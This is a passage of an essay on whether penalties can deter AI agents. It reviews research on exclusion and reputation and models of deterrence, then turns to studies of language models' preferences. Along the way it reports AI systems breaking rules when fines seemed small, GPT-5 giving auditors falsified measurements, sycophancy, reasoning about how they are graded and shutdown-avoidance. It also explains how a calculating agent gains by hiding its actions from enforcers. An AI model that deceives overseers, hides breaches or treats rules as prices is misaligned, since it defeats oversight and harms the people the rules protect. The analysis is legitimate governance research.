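In *Law without the State* (2013), Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast use cases like this to argue that law does not need a central enforcer. By declaring a person an outlaw, a court tells everyone at once that he has lost his protection. According to Leibo and colleagues' summary of the argument, courts that can do this can support a robust legal system even if the state is weak.

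Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, set out the reasoning in a model with one seller and two buyers. Suppose the seller can gain 15 by cheating a buyer, and each buyer's business is worth 10 to him in the next period. If only the victim stays away, the seller loses 10 and still gains overall, but if both buyers stay away, he loses 20, which is more than he gained by cheating.

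The buyers cannot confer, and they may honestly disagree about what counts as cheating, such as whether a late delivery is a breach or bad luck. A buyer gives something up by boycotting and achieves nothing alone, so neither will start a boycott without expecting the other to join. They need a public source that classifies conduct as acceptable or not, and each must know that the other consults it. In Iceland, the Law Speaker filled this role. He was an official who recited the law from memory at the yearly assembly.

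A buyer will follow a shared source in deciding when to boycott a seller only if it condemns the things she cares about often enough to make the boycotts worthwhile. If either of the two buyers drops out, the arrangement collapses. Hadfield and Weingast infer that the rules must protect everyone whose help in enforcement is essential, and must be clear, stable and open to argument.

This explains how people could coordinate, but enforcement also requires someone able to act on the judgment. In one Icelandic saga, the outlaw Grettir the Strong survives for nearly twenty years, partly because he is hard to kill. The system broke down after a few powerful families gained control of most of the country and fought one another for decades. The Icelanders submitted to the Norwegian king in 1262.

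### Expulsion in the laboratory

Experiments avoid some of these historical uncertainties, and the public goods game shows why expulsion might work. If the others expel the free rider who gained 12 tokens, he earns 20 tokens a round instead of 32, so one round outside cancels his gain. Unlike a fine, expulsion costs the others nothing, since they earn 24 tokens each whether he leaves or stays and contributes nothing.

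Matthias Cinyabuguma, Talbot Page and Louis Putterman let players vote one another out in *Cooperation under the Threat of Expulsion in a Public Goods Experiment* (2005). Contributions rose to nearly 100% of what players had, and the groups earned significantly more than groups that could not expel anyone. Fines had raised contributions to only 90%, even in Boston.

Temporary exclusion can be enough to deter people. *Gossip and Ostracism Promote Cooperation in Groups* (2014), by Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Michael Schultz, describes a game with 216 people. Players moved between groups and could send a note about a former partner to that person's next group, which could then exclude the person for a round. Players readily sent these notes, and contributions rose. After being excluded, players contributed about as much as those who had never been excluded.

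These players could see or learn exactly what everyone had contributed, and the experimenters carried out every expulsion. Outside the laboratory, it is harder to find out what each member contributed and to make sure that expulsions are carried out.

### Licences, contracts and accounts

A regulator can bar people from a profession by taking away their licences. A doctor who loses her licence loses the difference between a doctor's income and what her next best job pays, every year until she would have retired. Few studies measure how much misconduct this prevents, but there is good evidence on what happens to financial advisers in the United States, who must register and whose disciplinary records are public.

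Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru tracked all of these advisers from 2005 to 2015 in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019). About half of those caught in misconduct lost their jobs. Of these, 44% found another job in the industry within a year. Advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. The records were public, but some firms were evidently willing to hire advisers who had them. The study could not measure how many other advisers stayed honest because they feared losing their jobs.

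Debarment is a ban on bidding for public contracts. In 2013 the World Bank debarred a subsidiary of the Canadian engineering company SNC-Lavalin, and more than 100 affiliates, for ten years over misconduct connected with a bridge in Bangladesh. Since 2010 five development banks have honoured one another's bans of more than a year, much as the diamond exchanges enforce one another's judgments.

Debarment, a ban on winning public contracts, is a serious threat to a company that depends on them, but the government may also depend on the company. When Siemens settled a worldwide bribery case in 2008, the parent company pleaded guilty to offences concerning its accounts and internal controls, not to bribery. This helped it avoid automatic exclusion from public contracts in Europe. An American defence agency confirmed that Siemens could keep supplying the US government. Researchers have little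 direct evidence on how much debarment reduces bribery, and cases like this suggest that the largest companies have less to fear from it.

Online communities exclude people far more often. In 2015 the discussion site Reddit closed several forums for harassment. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan et al., 2017) followed the users of two of them, one devoted to mocking fat people and the other to racism. More of these users than expected stopped using their accounts, and those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%. Some who stayed may have feared a further ban, but others had lost the place where they used to talk that way, which is incapacitation rather than deterrence. The study could not show what the people who left did on other sites.

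Exclusion has more force for someone who earns a living in an online community. *But Can You Draw It Live?* (2026) describes contests among people who sell and commission digital art. An artist suspected of using generative AI has to draw live on a stream, with money staked on the verdict. Participants cared less about the stake than about the blacklisting, public warnings and lost commissions that followed a loss. Even pulling out could damage an artist, because others often took it as a confession. But some accused artists carried on denying everything, particularly if their customers came from outside the community, because they had little to lose from being excluded.

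### Shame and material loss

People who lose standing may lose income, but they may also feel ashamed, and shame can hurt even if they lose nothing else. Outside the laboratory, lost income and shame usually occur together, so it is hard to tell which of them deters people.

When a company loses standing, the harm is closest to purely material, because a company has no feelings, although its managers do. Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin studied 585 American companies that regulators had pursued for misstating their accounts (*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, 2008). They estimated each company's reputational loss, which is the market value it lost beyond its legal penalties and the correction of its inflated accounts. These losses were more than 7.5 times as large as all the legal penalties.

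By contrast, *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005), by Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly, found that companies that broke environmental rules lost about as much market value as the legal penalties would explain, with no sign of a further loss from damaged reputation. A likely reason is that investors who have been misled expect it to happen again, whereas a polluter's customers are usually not the people it harms. If so, partners withdraw to protect themselves, as Greif's merchants did, and their withdrawal gives much less support to norms that protect strangers.

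Disapproval seems to affect people even when it costs them no money, but to wear off if no penalty follows. *Monetary and Nonmonetary Punishment in the Voluntary Contributions Mechanism* (2003), by David Masclet, Charles Noussair and colleagues, tested this with a public goods game. Players in one version could fine each other, while players in another could only assign points to express disapproval, which cost nobody any money. Both versions raised contributions by a similar amount at first, but the fines worked better over time.

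Anya Samek and Roman Sheremeta also found, in *Recognizing Contributors* (2014), that publicly identifying only the lowest contributors raised contributions as much as identifying everyone. Identifying only the highest had no significant effect, so people seem to have cared more about avoiding shame than about earning praise.

Exclusion can hurt people even when it saves them money. Ilja van Beest and Kipling Williams had people play a computer game of catch (*When Inclusion Costs and Ostracism Pays, Ostracism Still Hurts*, 2006). In one version, players lost money whenever they received the ball, but they still felt worse if the others left them out. None of them had broken a norm, so they felt the pain of rejection rather than shame. A community that expels an offender can rely on both.

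Disapproval also affects people who are not its target. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) stresses that sanctions, from gossip to ostracism, show bystanders what a community accepts. A newcomer who sees others shun someone for cheating learns the rule without breaking it.

Like a company, an AI agent can lose business even if it has no feelings. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that an agent has no fear or shame, and *Governing AI Agents* (2025) doubts that informal sanctions can work on agents that are insensitive to reputation.

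### What exclusion depends on

Exclusion requires partners to remember what a person did before. The Maghribi traders kept letters, and the diamond club has its arbitrators' decisions. The offender must also be able to remember, or the exclusion will not teach him anything.

The victim's memory of an offence protects others only if the information spreads. People gain little personally from warning others, though the players in the gossip experiment did so readily. Clubs and registers make sharing this information routine and help partners agree on whether an offence took place.

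The record of an offence must also stay attached to the offender. People cannot easily change their bodies or their relationships, a difficulty that Leibo and colleagues call "identity friction". There is much less of this friction online. A participant quoted in *But Can You Draw It Live?* said of a banned artist that "if he can open one new account he can open five".

Finally, the offender must have a future in the community that he values. Manfred Milinski, Dirk Semmann and Hans-Jürgen Krambeck alternated a public goods game with rounds in which players could help one another and see how others had behaved (*Reputation Helps Solve the "Tragedy of the Commons"*, 2002). Contributions stayed high while players expected more helping rounds, but quickly dropped to zero once they expected no more.

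Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu reported in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (2010) that after a seller on the auction site eBay received a first negative review, the seller's weekly sales went from growing by 5% to shrinking by 8%. That is a heavy penalty for a seller who plans to stay. But sellers who were about to leave the site received negative reviews at a higher rate than their average over their whole time there, probably in part because they no longer had a reputation to protect.

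## The argument that an artificial agent can be deterred

The case for deterring AI agents takes Becker's model, in which offenders weigh what they may gain against what they may lose, and applies it to software. A penalty deters an agent from breaking a rule if five conditions hold:

1. The agent learns of the rule and the penalty before it acts.
2. The penalty takes away something the agent's goals need.
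3. The penalty falls on the agent that broke the rule.
4. The agent expects to lose more from the penalty than it gains from the breach.
5. The agent's choices respond to that comparison.

Some of these five conditions already hold for people, since nearly everyone needs money and liberty, and a person has only one body for a court to lock up. Somebody may have to arrange all five for an AI agent.

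Suppose an online marketplace holds a $500 bond from every selling agent and keeps it if the agent lists goods that don't exist. The threat has no effect on an agent that never reads the marketplace's terms. It has little effect on an agent whose only goal is to complete today's sales, since it can still do that after losing the bond. If the marketplace can't tell two agents apart, it may take the bond from the wrong one. If a false listing brings in $10,000, losing $500 still leaves a large profit. And an agent might work out that honesty pays better but post the false listing anyway, because its instructions tell it to sell as much as possible.

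Arbel, Goldstein and Salib argue that penalties can deprive an artificial agent of something it needs. Under their resource constraint thesis, an agent needs money, energy and above all computing power whatever its goal, because it can't run without computing power. AI safety researchers usually cite the same need as a danger, since it gives agents with very different goals a reason to acquire resources. The thesis is more convincing for an agent that runs a business for years than for one that finishes its job in ten minutes and has no use for money afterwards. Some goals may even make a sanction welcome. In one study in *Guardrails Between Agents*, one agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions. Its profile instructions were to create conflict, and it treated being reported as more conflict.

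Arbel and colleagues use the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty, to show why the penalty must reach the right agent. Anna gets the blame whichever twin misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. But if both twins are happy as long as either gets what she wants, one can take the punishment while the other carries on, so a court would have to punish both. Copies of an AI model could resemble either pair of twins, depending on whether they share goals.

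### The machina economica

In *'Hard AI Crime'* (2024), the legal scholars Nerantzi and Sartor work out the argument in detail for a program that trades on financial markets. Its owner tells it to maximise profit, and it discovers spoofing, which means placing large orders with the intention of cancelling them before anyone can fill them. The orders mislead other traders about demand. Navinder Sarao, a human trader in Britain, did this in 2010 and, by Nerantzi and Sartor's account, set off a crash that wiped about a trillion dollars off American markets in 20 minutes.

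The authorities could trace that scheme to Sarao. But if a self-learning program came up with spoofing by itself, and its owner neither intended nor could have foreseen it, nobody could be convicted, because the program lacks the capacity for moral reasoning that criminal responsibility requires. Nerantzi and Sartor call this a hard AI crime. They suggest setting blame aside and asking only whether a sanction would change what the program does.

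Critics of Becker's model object that real offenders are often poorly informed and irrational, and that it is wrong to punish people merely to deter crime. Nerantzi and Sartor think neither objection applies to a machine that is designed to calculate and has no moral rights. They call such a machine a *machina economica*, after *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational person of economic theory. It predicts the possible results of each action, gives each result a utility and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. For example, a selling agent might value each percentage point of market share at €2,000. If a price rise would bring in €20,000 but lose 15 points of market share, worth €30,000, the agent does not raise the price.

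The trading program in the example pursues only its user's interests. Honest trading is worth 2 units of utility, and undetected manipulation is worth 10. The authorities detect manipulation 20% of the time. Without a legal sanction, the program loses only 2 units when it is detected, through damage to its reputation.

| Choice | Detected (20%) | Undetected (80%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
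| Manipulate, no sanction | 8 | 10 | 9.6 |
| Manipulate, sanction of 100 | −92 | 10 | −10.4 |
| Trade honestly | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Without a sanction, the program manipulates the market because manipulation has a value of 9.6 and honest trading has a value of 2. A sanction of 100 lowers the value of manipulation to −10.4, so the program trades honestly.

A much smaller sanction would also have worked. If p is the probability of detection and S is the sanction, the expected utility of manipulation is:

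p × (8 − S) + (1 − p) × 10 = 10 − p × (S + 2)

This is less than the 2 units from honest trading when:

S > 8/p − 2

The break-even sanction is 38 when the chance of detection is 20%, 158 when it is 5%, and 798 when it is 1%. A sanction of 100 is therefore more than enough at 20%, but at 5% manipulation still has an expected value of 4.9, and the program returns to manipulating.

In this formula, p is the program's own estimate of the chance of detection, which may differ from the true rate. The program may also be able to lower p by hiding what it does. Without a sanction it has little reason to do so, since cutting p from 20% to 5% raises the value of manipulation only from 9.6 to 9.9. With a sanction of 100, the same cut raises it from −10.4 to 4.9. A heavy sanction therefore gives a calculating agent a strong motive to hide, unless hiding is difficult or is itself penalized.

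### How large the sanction should be

Nerantzi and Sartor want the sanction for a crime to be larger than both the harm to the victims and the offender's gain. Civil damages usually cover only the harm, so they allow an activity to continue if it is worth more than the damage it does. For example, a factory that makes something useful may pay for some pollution and stay open. Market manipulation has no such value, so the sanction is meant to stop it completely.

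Nerantzi and Sartor still oppose enormous sanctions, partly because the enforcer may accuse an innocent agent and partly because breaking a rule is occasionally justified, as in self-defence or an emergency. A program without moral judgement can't recognise such cases directly. But if the sanction is high rather than unlimited, the program will still break the rule when the benefit is exceptionally large. They admit that this is an imperfect substitute for judgement. It would work badly for the trading program, which counts only benefits to its user and so would break the rule for a big enough profit but not to rescue a stranger.

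Even the right fine fails if the agent is judgment-proof, and an operator could make it so deliberately by keeping its account nearly empty.

The trading example shows that a calculating machine would respond to the right sanction, but it assumes that such a machine exists. The program in the example has the size of the sanction and an estimate of the risk as inputs, and it treats its user's losses as its own. Nerantzi and Sartor acknowledged in 2024 that such machines were still rare and mostly confined to laboratories and universities.

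### Whether agents weigh penalties without special design

Researchers disagree about whether somebody has to build this calculation into an agent. Nerantzi and Sartor would require companies that deploy calculating agents to include expected sanctions in the agents' calculations or make the agents obey the law in some other way. *AI Crime*, a criminal law research project at the Max Planck Institute, suggests an "AI deterrence formula" for the same purpose. It would punish only people, namely those who fail to give their agents such a mechanism or who delegate to them carelessly.

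Arbel and colleagues think that any competent goal-directed system will respond to penalties without needing a formula. Agents already adjust to obstacles and disadvantages. If a software library is missing, an agent finds another way to do the job, and if a computer is too slow, it moves the work to the cloud. A legal penalty is another disadvantage. An agent doesn't have to be conscious to respond to it, since even *E. coli* bacteria move towards nutrients and away from toxins. The agent also doesn't need to be trained in the law or respect it. Arbel and colleagues' online simulation lets readers change the legal consequences and watch how language models respond.

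The comparison with obstacles supports only part of this claim. A missing library stops the agent's work immediately and every time, whereas a fine is uncertain and may arrive months later, when the task is finished and the instance that did it no longer exists. An agent that is very good at getting round obstacles may have no reason to care about such a fine. The argument is stronger for agents that keep running, hold their own resources and have plans that a fine would disrupt.

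Simulations of human society are weak evidence that artificial agents can be deterred. In *Law in Silico* (2025), language models playing citizens committed fewer crimes as the punishment they expected became harsher. But a model playing a citizen is imitating people, and it learned from text that often describes people fearing prison.

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) reports a more direct test, in which twelve language models acted as purchasing assistants at a simulated company. Most were open-weight models, which anyone can download, rather than the most capable systems. The instructions told the assistant to watch costs, and stated that a new regulation required environmentally certified suppliers for purchases over $1,000. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so obeying the rule cost an extra $2,400.

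When the instructions stated the rule as a command and mentioned no penalty, ten of the twelve models always obeyed. Okamoto and colleagues then added that audits were unlikely and that the fine was $2,400. Five models still obeyed every time, but compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% for Gemma 4. When the fine was $7,200 and an audit was likely, Gemini's compliance returned to 100%. At $7,200, the expected fine exceeds the saving if the chance of detection is above one in three.

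Gemini therefore responded to the size and likelihood of the fine, as the deterrence argument predicts. But a pure *machina economica* would have bought from the cheapest supplier when there was no fine, whereas Gemini obeyed the rule until it had a price to compare with the saving, much like the parents at the Haifa day-care centres. In both cases, this could be because the fine became a price or because it revealed how mild the consequences were. The five models that never broke the rule show that a weak penalty can also have no effect because an agent is already obeying.

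### Agents without stable preferences

The trading program always values the same outcome in the same way, but language models may not. Mazeika and colleagues reported in 2025 that models' choices between pairs of outcomes fit a utility function, and that the fit improved as models grew larger. If so, one could in principle work out what a model would lose from a penalty. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested whether such preferences carry over to new cases.

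One test used six variations on each of 100 of the outcomes, three with less of whatever made the outcome attractive and three with more. The models chose between each version and 30 fixed alternatives. A model with coherent preferences should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 met this standard in 41.3% of the comparisons, and in 58.6% when it reasoned before answering. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini reached 74.3% with reasoning, so a larger model was not necessarily more coherent. The test is strict, because one small dip across the seven versions counts as a failure. Still, if a model treated penalties in the same way, a harsher one could sometimes deter it less than a milder one.

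Even a stable preference may not motivate an agent. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, established which outcomes seven models preferred, such as saving lives in one country rather than another. They then gave the models writing and translation tasks, and said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Language-model judges compared pairs of entries without knowing what was at stake. They preferred the work done for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When Zhou and Ackerman simply urged the models to do well, the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time, so the models could have done better work.

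This is a problem for any plan to deter a model by finding out what it prefers and threatening to take it away. But Zhou and Ackerman tested rewards rather than penalties, and the rewards had nothing to do with the task. A model doesn't need a sponsor's donation to write an essay, for example. A penalty that cuts off an agent's access to a tool halfway through a job might work differently.

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) report evidence more favourable to deterrence in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*. They offered models a choice between a certain number of tokens and a 50% chance of 20 tokens, which is worth 10 on average. GPT-4.1 took the certain amount once it reached about 7.6 tokens. The newer GPT-5.6 waited until about 9.5, which counts as risk-neutral because the offers were in whole tokens. Rewording the question made little difference to most of the newest models. Mikaelson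 and colleagues say this is probably because these models calculate the expected value, which is the same however the question is phrased. Consistent with this, older models came closer to the expected value when they reasoned before answering.

A *machina economica* has to compare averages in this way. Claude Opus 5, however, was more cautious, and its answers varied more with the wording. Several leading models also became more cautious as the sums increased. With $10 million at stake on average, Claude Sonnet 5 would accept about 24% less than the gamble was worth to avoid the risk. If models treat fines similarly, this caution makes rare, heavy fines more effective, as it does with people. But Mikaelson and colleagues tested only even odds, whereas a heavy fine for a breach that is hard to detect is a small chance of a large loss.

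A model can calculate the value of tokens correctly without wanting them. The gambles show that recent models can make the comparison that deterrence relies on, but Zhou and Ackerman's results suggest that models may not be motivated by what they say they prefer.

A penalty can deter an agent that has no consistent utility function, as long as a larger penalty makes the agent less likely to break the rule in the situation it faces. Fines often deter people, whose preferences are also inconsistent. But without stable utilities, nobody can calculate that a sanction of 39 is enough and 37 is not. An enforcer would have to test each model, including each new release, to find out.

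### Making the agent obey the law instead

If designers can make an agent weigh penalties, perhaps they could make it obey the law directly. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose this in *Law-Following AI* (2025), describing agents that would be loyal to their users but would refuse to break the law for them.

They contrast these agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when it suits their users. A henchman may behave well most of the time, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit to avoid attention, but it will break the law whenever that seems worth the risk. Nerantzi and Sartor's trading program is a henchman in this sense. Under a sanction of 100, it trades honestly when the chance of detection is 20% but manipulates the market when the chance is 5%, whereas a law-following program would trade honestly in both cases.

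O'Keefe and colleagues connect this with an old argument in legal philosophy. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described a "bad man" who wants to know the law only to predict what will happen to him. H. L. A. Hart thought that people can also accept a rule as a standard for their own conduct, which he called taking an "internal point of view". Society can choose not to build machines that behave like the bad man, even though it can't avoid having some people who do.

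The difference matters most in government. A human official who receives an illegal order may refuse because she respects the law or because she fears prosecution. A henchman does not fear prosecution for itself and cares only about trouble for the person it serves. If that person has legal immunity, the henchman has almost no reason to refuse. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore suggest that anyone who wants to deploy an agent in such high-stakes settings should first have to show that it follows the law.

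The proposal concentrates on core parts of criminal, constitutional and tort law, and lets agents take some legal risks. It also requires a change in the law, which now imposes duties only on persons. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, argues for giving agents duties without rights. The alternative is to ask whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law. That question is hard to answer when an agent deals with hundreds of people at once or delegates work to copies of itself. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) discusses how to put such ideas into practice. For example, regulators could require companies that provide coding agents to test regularly whether the agents respect copyright, and to publish the results.

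Nerantzi and Sartor accept that engineers could build a machine that obeys the law, which they call a *machina legalis*, and that it could handle some exceptions. But they give several reasons to design sanctions for machines that calculate whether to obey.

One argument for relying on deterrence is simplicity. An agent that weighs penalties against profits can use a single mechanism to make money and stay within the law, while a law-obeying agent needs a separate module to overrule its calculations. This argument is less persuasive for agents built on language models, which can read a statute in ordinary English. The calculating agent also needs more information than the law-obeying one, because it has to know what the law forbids and then estimate the chance of detection and the size of the penalty.

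Another reason is that, under the law, paying is sometimes preferable to complying. American courts generally allow a company to break a contract and pay damages if that is more efficient. A machine that always kept its contracts could not do this. But a designer could treat contracts differently from crimes, and Nerantzi and Sartor themselves suggest a hybrid that never commits the gravest crimes, such as homicide, and counts lesser offences very heavily against an action.

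Their best reply is that the law must deal with machines that are indifferent to it, just as it deals with bad men. O'Keefe and colleagues give two reasons to expect such machines. Current training methods often fail to make models follow the rules they are given, and an agent that faithfully does what its user wants will break the law if the user wants it to. *Superintelligence and Law* warns that existing ways of making agents obey the law may not work on faster and more capable agents.

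This reply is stronger if agents weigh penalties without special design. If a designer has to build in a deterrence formula, a criminal who wants an agent to help commit crimes will leave it out, and a developer who tried and failed to make an agent law-abiding may fail at the formula too. If Arbel and colleagues are right that taking account of an action's drawbacks is part of being competent, penalties could restrain agents whose training to obey the law has failed, which would make deterrence a useful second safeguard.

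The two approaches can also conflict. Deterrence requires the agent to know the penalty, but Gemini and Gemma obeyed the purchasing rule less often when told that the fine was small and unlikely. For models like these, Okamoto and colleagues advise companies to leave the size of the fine out of the instructions.

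## What an artificial agent cares about

A penalty deters an agent only if it takes away something the agent needs to achieve its goals. Anyone choosing a penalty therefore has to find out what those goals are and whether a fine, a ban or deletion would interfere with them.

### Caring without feeling

For the purposes of deterrence, an agent cares about something if it gives up other things to get it or keep it. A navigation program that accepts a ten-minute detour to avoid a $4 toll cares about tolls in this sense, and the longest detour it would accept shows how much. This definition does not require the program to dislike tolls. Whether AI systems can suffer is relevant to the separate question of whether it is right to punish them.

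Economists measure what people care about in much the same way. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) applied one of their standard methods to language models choosing between hotel rooms. In its simplest form, the method gives each room a score:

score = a × view − b × price

Here "view" is 1 if the room has one and 0 if it doesn't. The researcher offers the model many pairs of rooms and finds the values of a and b that best predict its choices. If a is 2 and b is 0.05, a view adds 2 points and each dollar of price subtracts 0.05 points, so the model would pay up to $40 for the view. Leading models' choices fitted this kind of formula well enough to give meaningful prices, though the prices differed between models.

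The money in such a test belongs to the traveller. If a model spends $40 of it on a view, that shows how the model shops for somebody else, which is weak evidence that it would make an effort to avoid a $40 fine.

A model may also know about a loss without acting on it. A post on the forum LessWrong, *training agents on the aftermath of their actions*, distinguishes "consequence knowledge", whether the model can explain what would happen, from "consequence salience", whether that information restrains it when it acts. Deterrence requires consequence salience, because a model that can describe how a company responds to a break-in might still give this little weight after a long struggle to get past an obstacle.

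### Where goals come from

An agent's goals have several sources, and only some of them give it a use for money.

During pretraining, the initial training on text, a model learns how people talk about fines, debts and death. It can therefore write convincingly as somebody who dreads them, but this skill doesn't mean it has the goal of avoiding them.

Reward training comes closer to creating goals. Arbel and colleagues argue that training models heavily to achieve objectives makes them inclined to pursue those objectives, as well as able to. A model may also learn to pursue approval itself. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that had learned that agreeable answers earn rewards, and it encouraged some users in dangerous ideas. Training can also draw a model's attention to how people grade it. OpenAI reported that a model's reasoning about tests and rewards, which the company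 calls "metagaming", had become very elaborate in some scenarios by the end of one stretch of training focused on capabilities. Researchers found it hard to say whether the model thought it was in training. An agent with that history might care a great deal about its grades without caring at all about how much money it has.

An operator can add a goal to an agent in one sentence. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes tests of whether GPT-5 would deceive people. In some of them, it gave auditors falsified measurements to avoid a regulatory violation. How deceptively it behaved depended significantly on the goals in its instructions, and in some tests those instructions stated that it had only one goal.

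The task then supplies narrower goals. Arbel and colleagues give the example of an agent planning a poetry reading, which must choose a venue, decide whom to invite and resolve scheduling conflicts. If the venue requires a deposit, the agent has a use for money, even though its instructions never mentioned it. Memory can extend a goal beyond the current session. An agent whose notes record a customer it hopes to win back next month will still have something to lose then, unless someone deletes the notes.

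All these sources are vague and often conflict, so even the operator who wrote the instructions can't be sure what the agent will pursue.

### Does every goal need resources?

The resource constraint thesis addresses the uncertainty about what an artificial agent wants. If every goal requires money, energy and computing power, an enforcer can threaten to take those away without knowing the agent's goals.

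But an agent can need a resource without needing the amount that a penalty takes. Everyone needs water, yet someone who lives beside a lake is no worse off when a thief takes a bucket of it.

Write V(R) for how well an agent expects to achieve its goal with resources R. A fine of F then costs the agent:

V(R) − V(R − F)

According to the thesis, V is very low when the agent has nothing. But deterrence depends on how much V falls when a fine F reduces the agent's resources from R to R − F, which the thesis doesn't specify. Suppose a translation agent has $300 to spend on computing and needs $40 to finish a book. A $260 fine leaves it with enough, but a $280 fine leaves it with only $20, so it has to stop halfway through.

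A defender of the thesis could reply that every extra dollar is worth something to the agent, because it is never certain that $40 will be enough. But the extra dollars may be worth very little. If the spare $260 raises the chance of finishing the book from 99.5% to 99.9%, losing it lowers that chance by 0.4 percentage points, and a shortcut that raises the chance by more than that is still worth taking. Nearly every agent has something to lose, but the threat of losing it may be too weak to deter many of them.

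It is easy to imagine an agent with a lot of spare money, but only if it has a goal it can finish. A program told to make as much profit as possible never has enough money, so any fine sets it back. Agents with open-ended goals, the kind that worry safety researchers most, are therefore the easiest to punish with fines.

Sanctions can come too late to affect an agent on a short task. Suppose an agent has one hour to fill in a tax return, and its operator has already paid for the computing. The agent loses nothing from a fine that arrives next month, but it would lose something if the tax office suspended its access for twenty minutes or the operator cut its time in half. The enforcer therefore has less than an hour to detect a breach and impose a sanction that matters to the agent.

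The thesis is also less straightforward if an agent expects an identical copy to replace it. According to Arbel and colleagues, much depends on whether its goals are "indexical", meaning that only the agent itself can achieve them. A person who wants to climb Kilimanjaro isn't satisfied when a friend climbs it. An agent that wants to help a customer itself loses everything if it is deleted, but one that only wants the customer to get help loses almost nothing, because the copy can carry on.

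A fine can still work on the second agent. If its copy inherits the account, emptying the account makes the job harder for whichever of them does it.

Promises have the same problem as threats. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, committed to preserving the weights of its retired models, partly because of behaviour aimed at avoiding shutdown. Arbel and colleagues point out that such a promise can reassure a system only if the thing preserved shares its goals. For example, preserving the weights does not help an instance that cares about finishing one conversation.

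An agent that wants to be shut down is the clearest exception to the claim about computing power. *Shutdown-Seeking AI* (2024), by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson, proposes building one as a safety measure. The agent's only final goal would be to be shut down, and its developers could make shutdown depend on doing useful work first. Taking away all its computing power would achieve that goal, so a threat of deletion would encourage it to break rules, and an enforcer would have to keep it running to punish it.

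### The same fine for three agents

Suppose a trading agent, a test-taking agent and an event-planning agent each face a $1,000 fine for breaking a rule.

The trader's goal is profit. Breaking the rule would bring in $600, but it would lose money on average if the chance of a fine is above 60%.

The test-taker wants a high score, and looking up forbidden material could gain it 5 points. A fine wouldn't deter it, even if it were certain to be fined, because it has plenty of money for computing and the examiners don't subtract fines from scores.

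The planner wants one concert to go ahead. It has $20,000 and puts the chance that this will be enough at 80%. With $19,000 the chance would be 65%. By using a forged fire certificate it could book a cheaper hall, which would raise the chance of the concert by 10 percentage points with either budget. If p is the probability that the fine arrives before the concert, the chance of success with the forgery is:

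(1 − p) × 90% + p × 75% = 90% − p × 15%

This is below the honest 80% when p is more than two-thirds.

| Agent | Gain from the breach | Loss from a $1,000 fine | Chance of a fine that deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trader | $600 | $1,000 | Above 60% |
| Test-taker | 5 points | No points | None |
| Event planner | 10 percentage points | 15 percentage points | Above 67% |

At a 70% chance of a fine, the trader and the planner obey, but the test-taker cheats. If the examiners took 10 points off the score instead, the test-taker would obey too, since it would expect to lose 7 points and gain only 5. A points deduction would not deter the trader.

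These results can reverse if circumstances change. If the test-taker had only $1,200 and needed $300 of it for computing, a fine before the test would leave it with enough for only two-thirds of the questions. Once the concert is over, the planner has as little use for money as the test-taker did in the original case.

An enforcer who doesn't know what an agent wants can't work any of this out. The obvious thing to do is ask the agent.

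### Do stated preferences predict choices?

Language models give surprisingly orderly answers when asked what they prefer. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) covered 500 possible outcomes, such as gaining money or saving a life. In some comparisons, models valued themselves above human beings, which might suggest that threatening to delete them would have a strong effect. On more open-ended questions, the largest models picked their highest-ranked outcome more than 60% of the time.

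Zhou and Ackerman first confirmed that the models' preferences were orderly. They fitted 28 rankings, one for each of seven models on each of four subjects, and used them to predict choices they had left out of the fitting. The predictions were right 94.4% of the time on average and never less than 88.9%. In the writing competition that followed, the models worked no harder for the outcomes they preferred. A measure of preference can therefore predict a model's answers very accurately and still be useless for finding an incentive.

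*Can LLMs Make Trade-offs Involving Stipulated Pain and Pleasure States?* (Geoff Keeling, Winnie Street and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment that tested whether models would give up points in a simple game, at least in words, to avoid pain or gain pleasure. The instructions said that the highest-scoring option would also cause the model pain, and the researchers varied the intensity. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave up points in most of their answers in at least one version of the game once the pain, or the pleasure offered for another option, was intense enough. Gemini 1.5 Pro avoided pain at any intensity.

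The models gave up points to avoid pain, which looks like caring under the functional definition. But both the points and the pain were only words in a prompt. A model trained on many descriptions of people avoiding pain may continue the text in the same way.

More recent work has compared what models say with what they do in games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) gave three models one-off decisions that economists use to measure concern for others. All three gave about equal weight to their own payoff and their partner's. The researchers then had the models play strategic games and inferred the preferences that would explain their moves. These preferences gave less weight to the partner's payoff and to the environment. Earlier research had shown that such one-off decisions predict strategic behaviour in people, but nobody had shown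 this for language models.

The result is mildly encouraging for sanctions, because a model that gives more weight to its own payoff in a negotiation than in a survey might respond more strongly to a fine than its survey answers would indicate. It also means that an enforcer shouldn't rely on a model's stated concern for the people it might harm.

*Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that researchers have begun to study what models choose in detailed scenarios, because stated preferences often differ from behaviour. Scenarios improve on surveys, but the model still loses nothing if it chooses badly.

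### Threats and rewards in prompts

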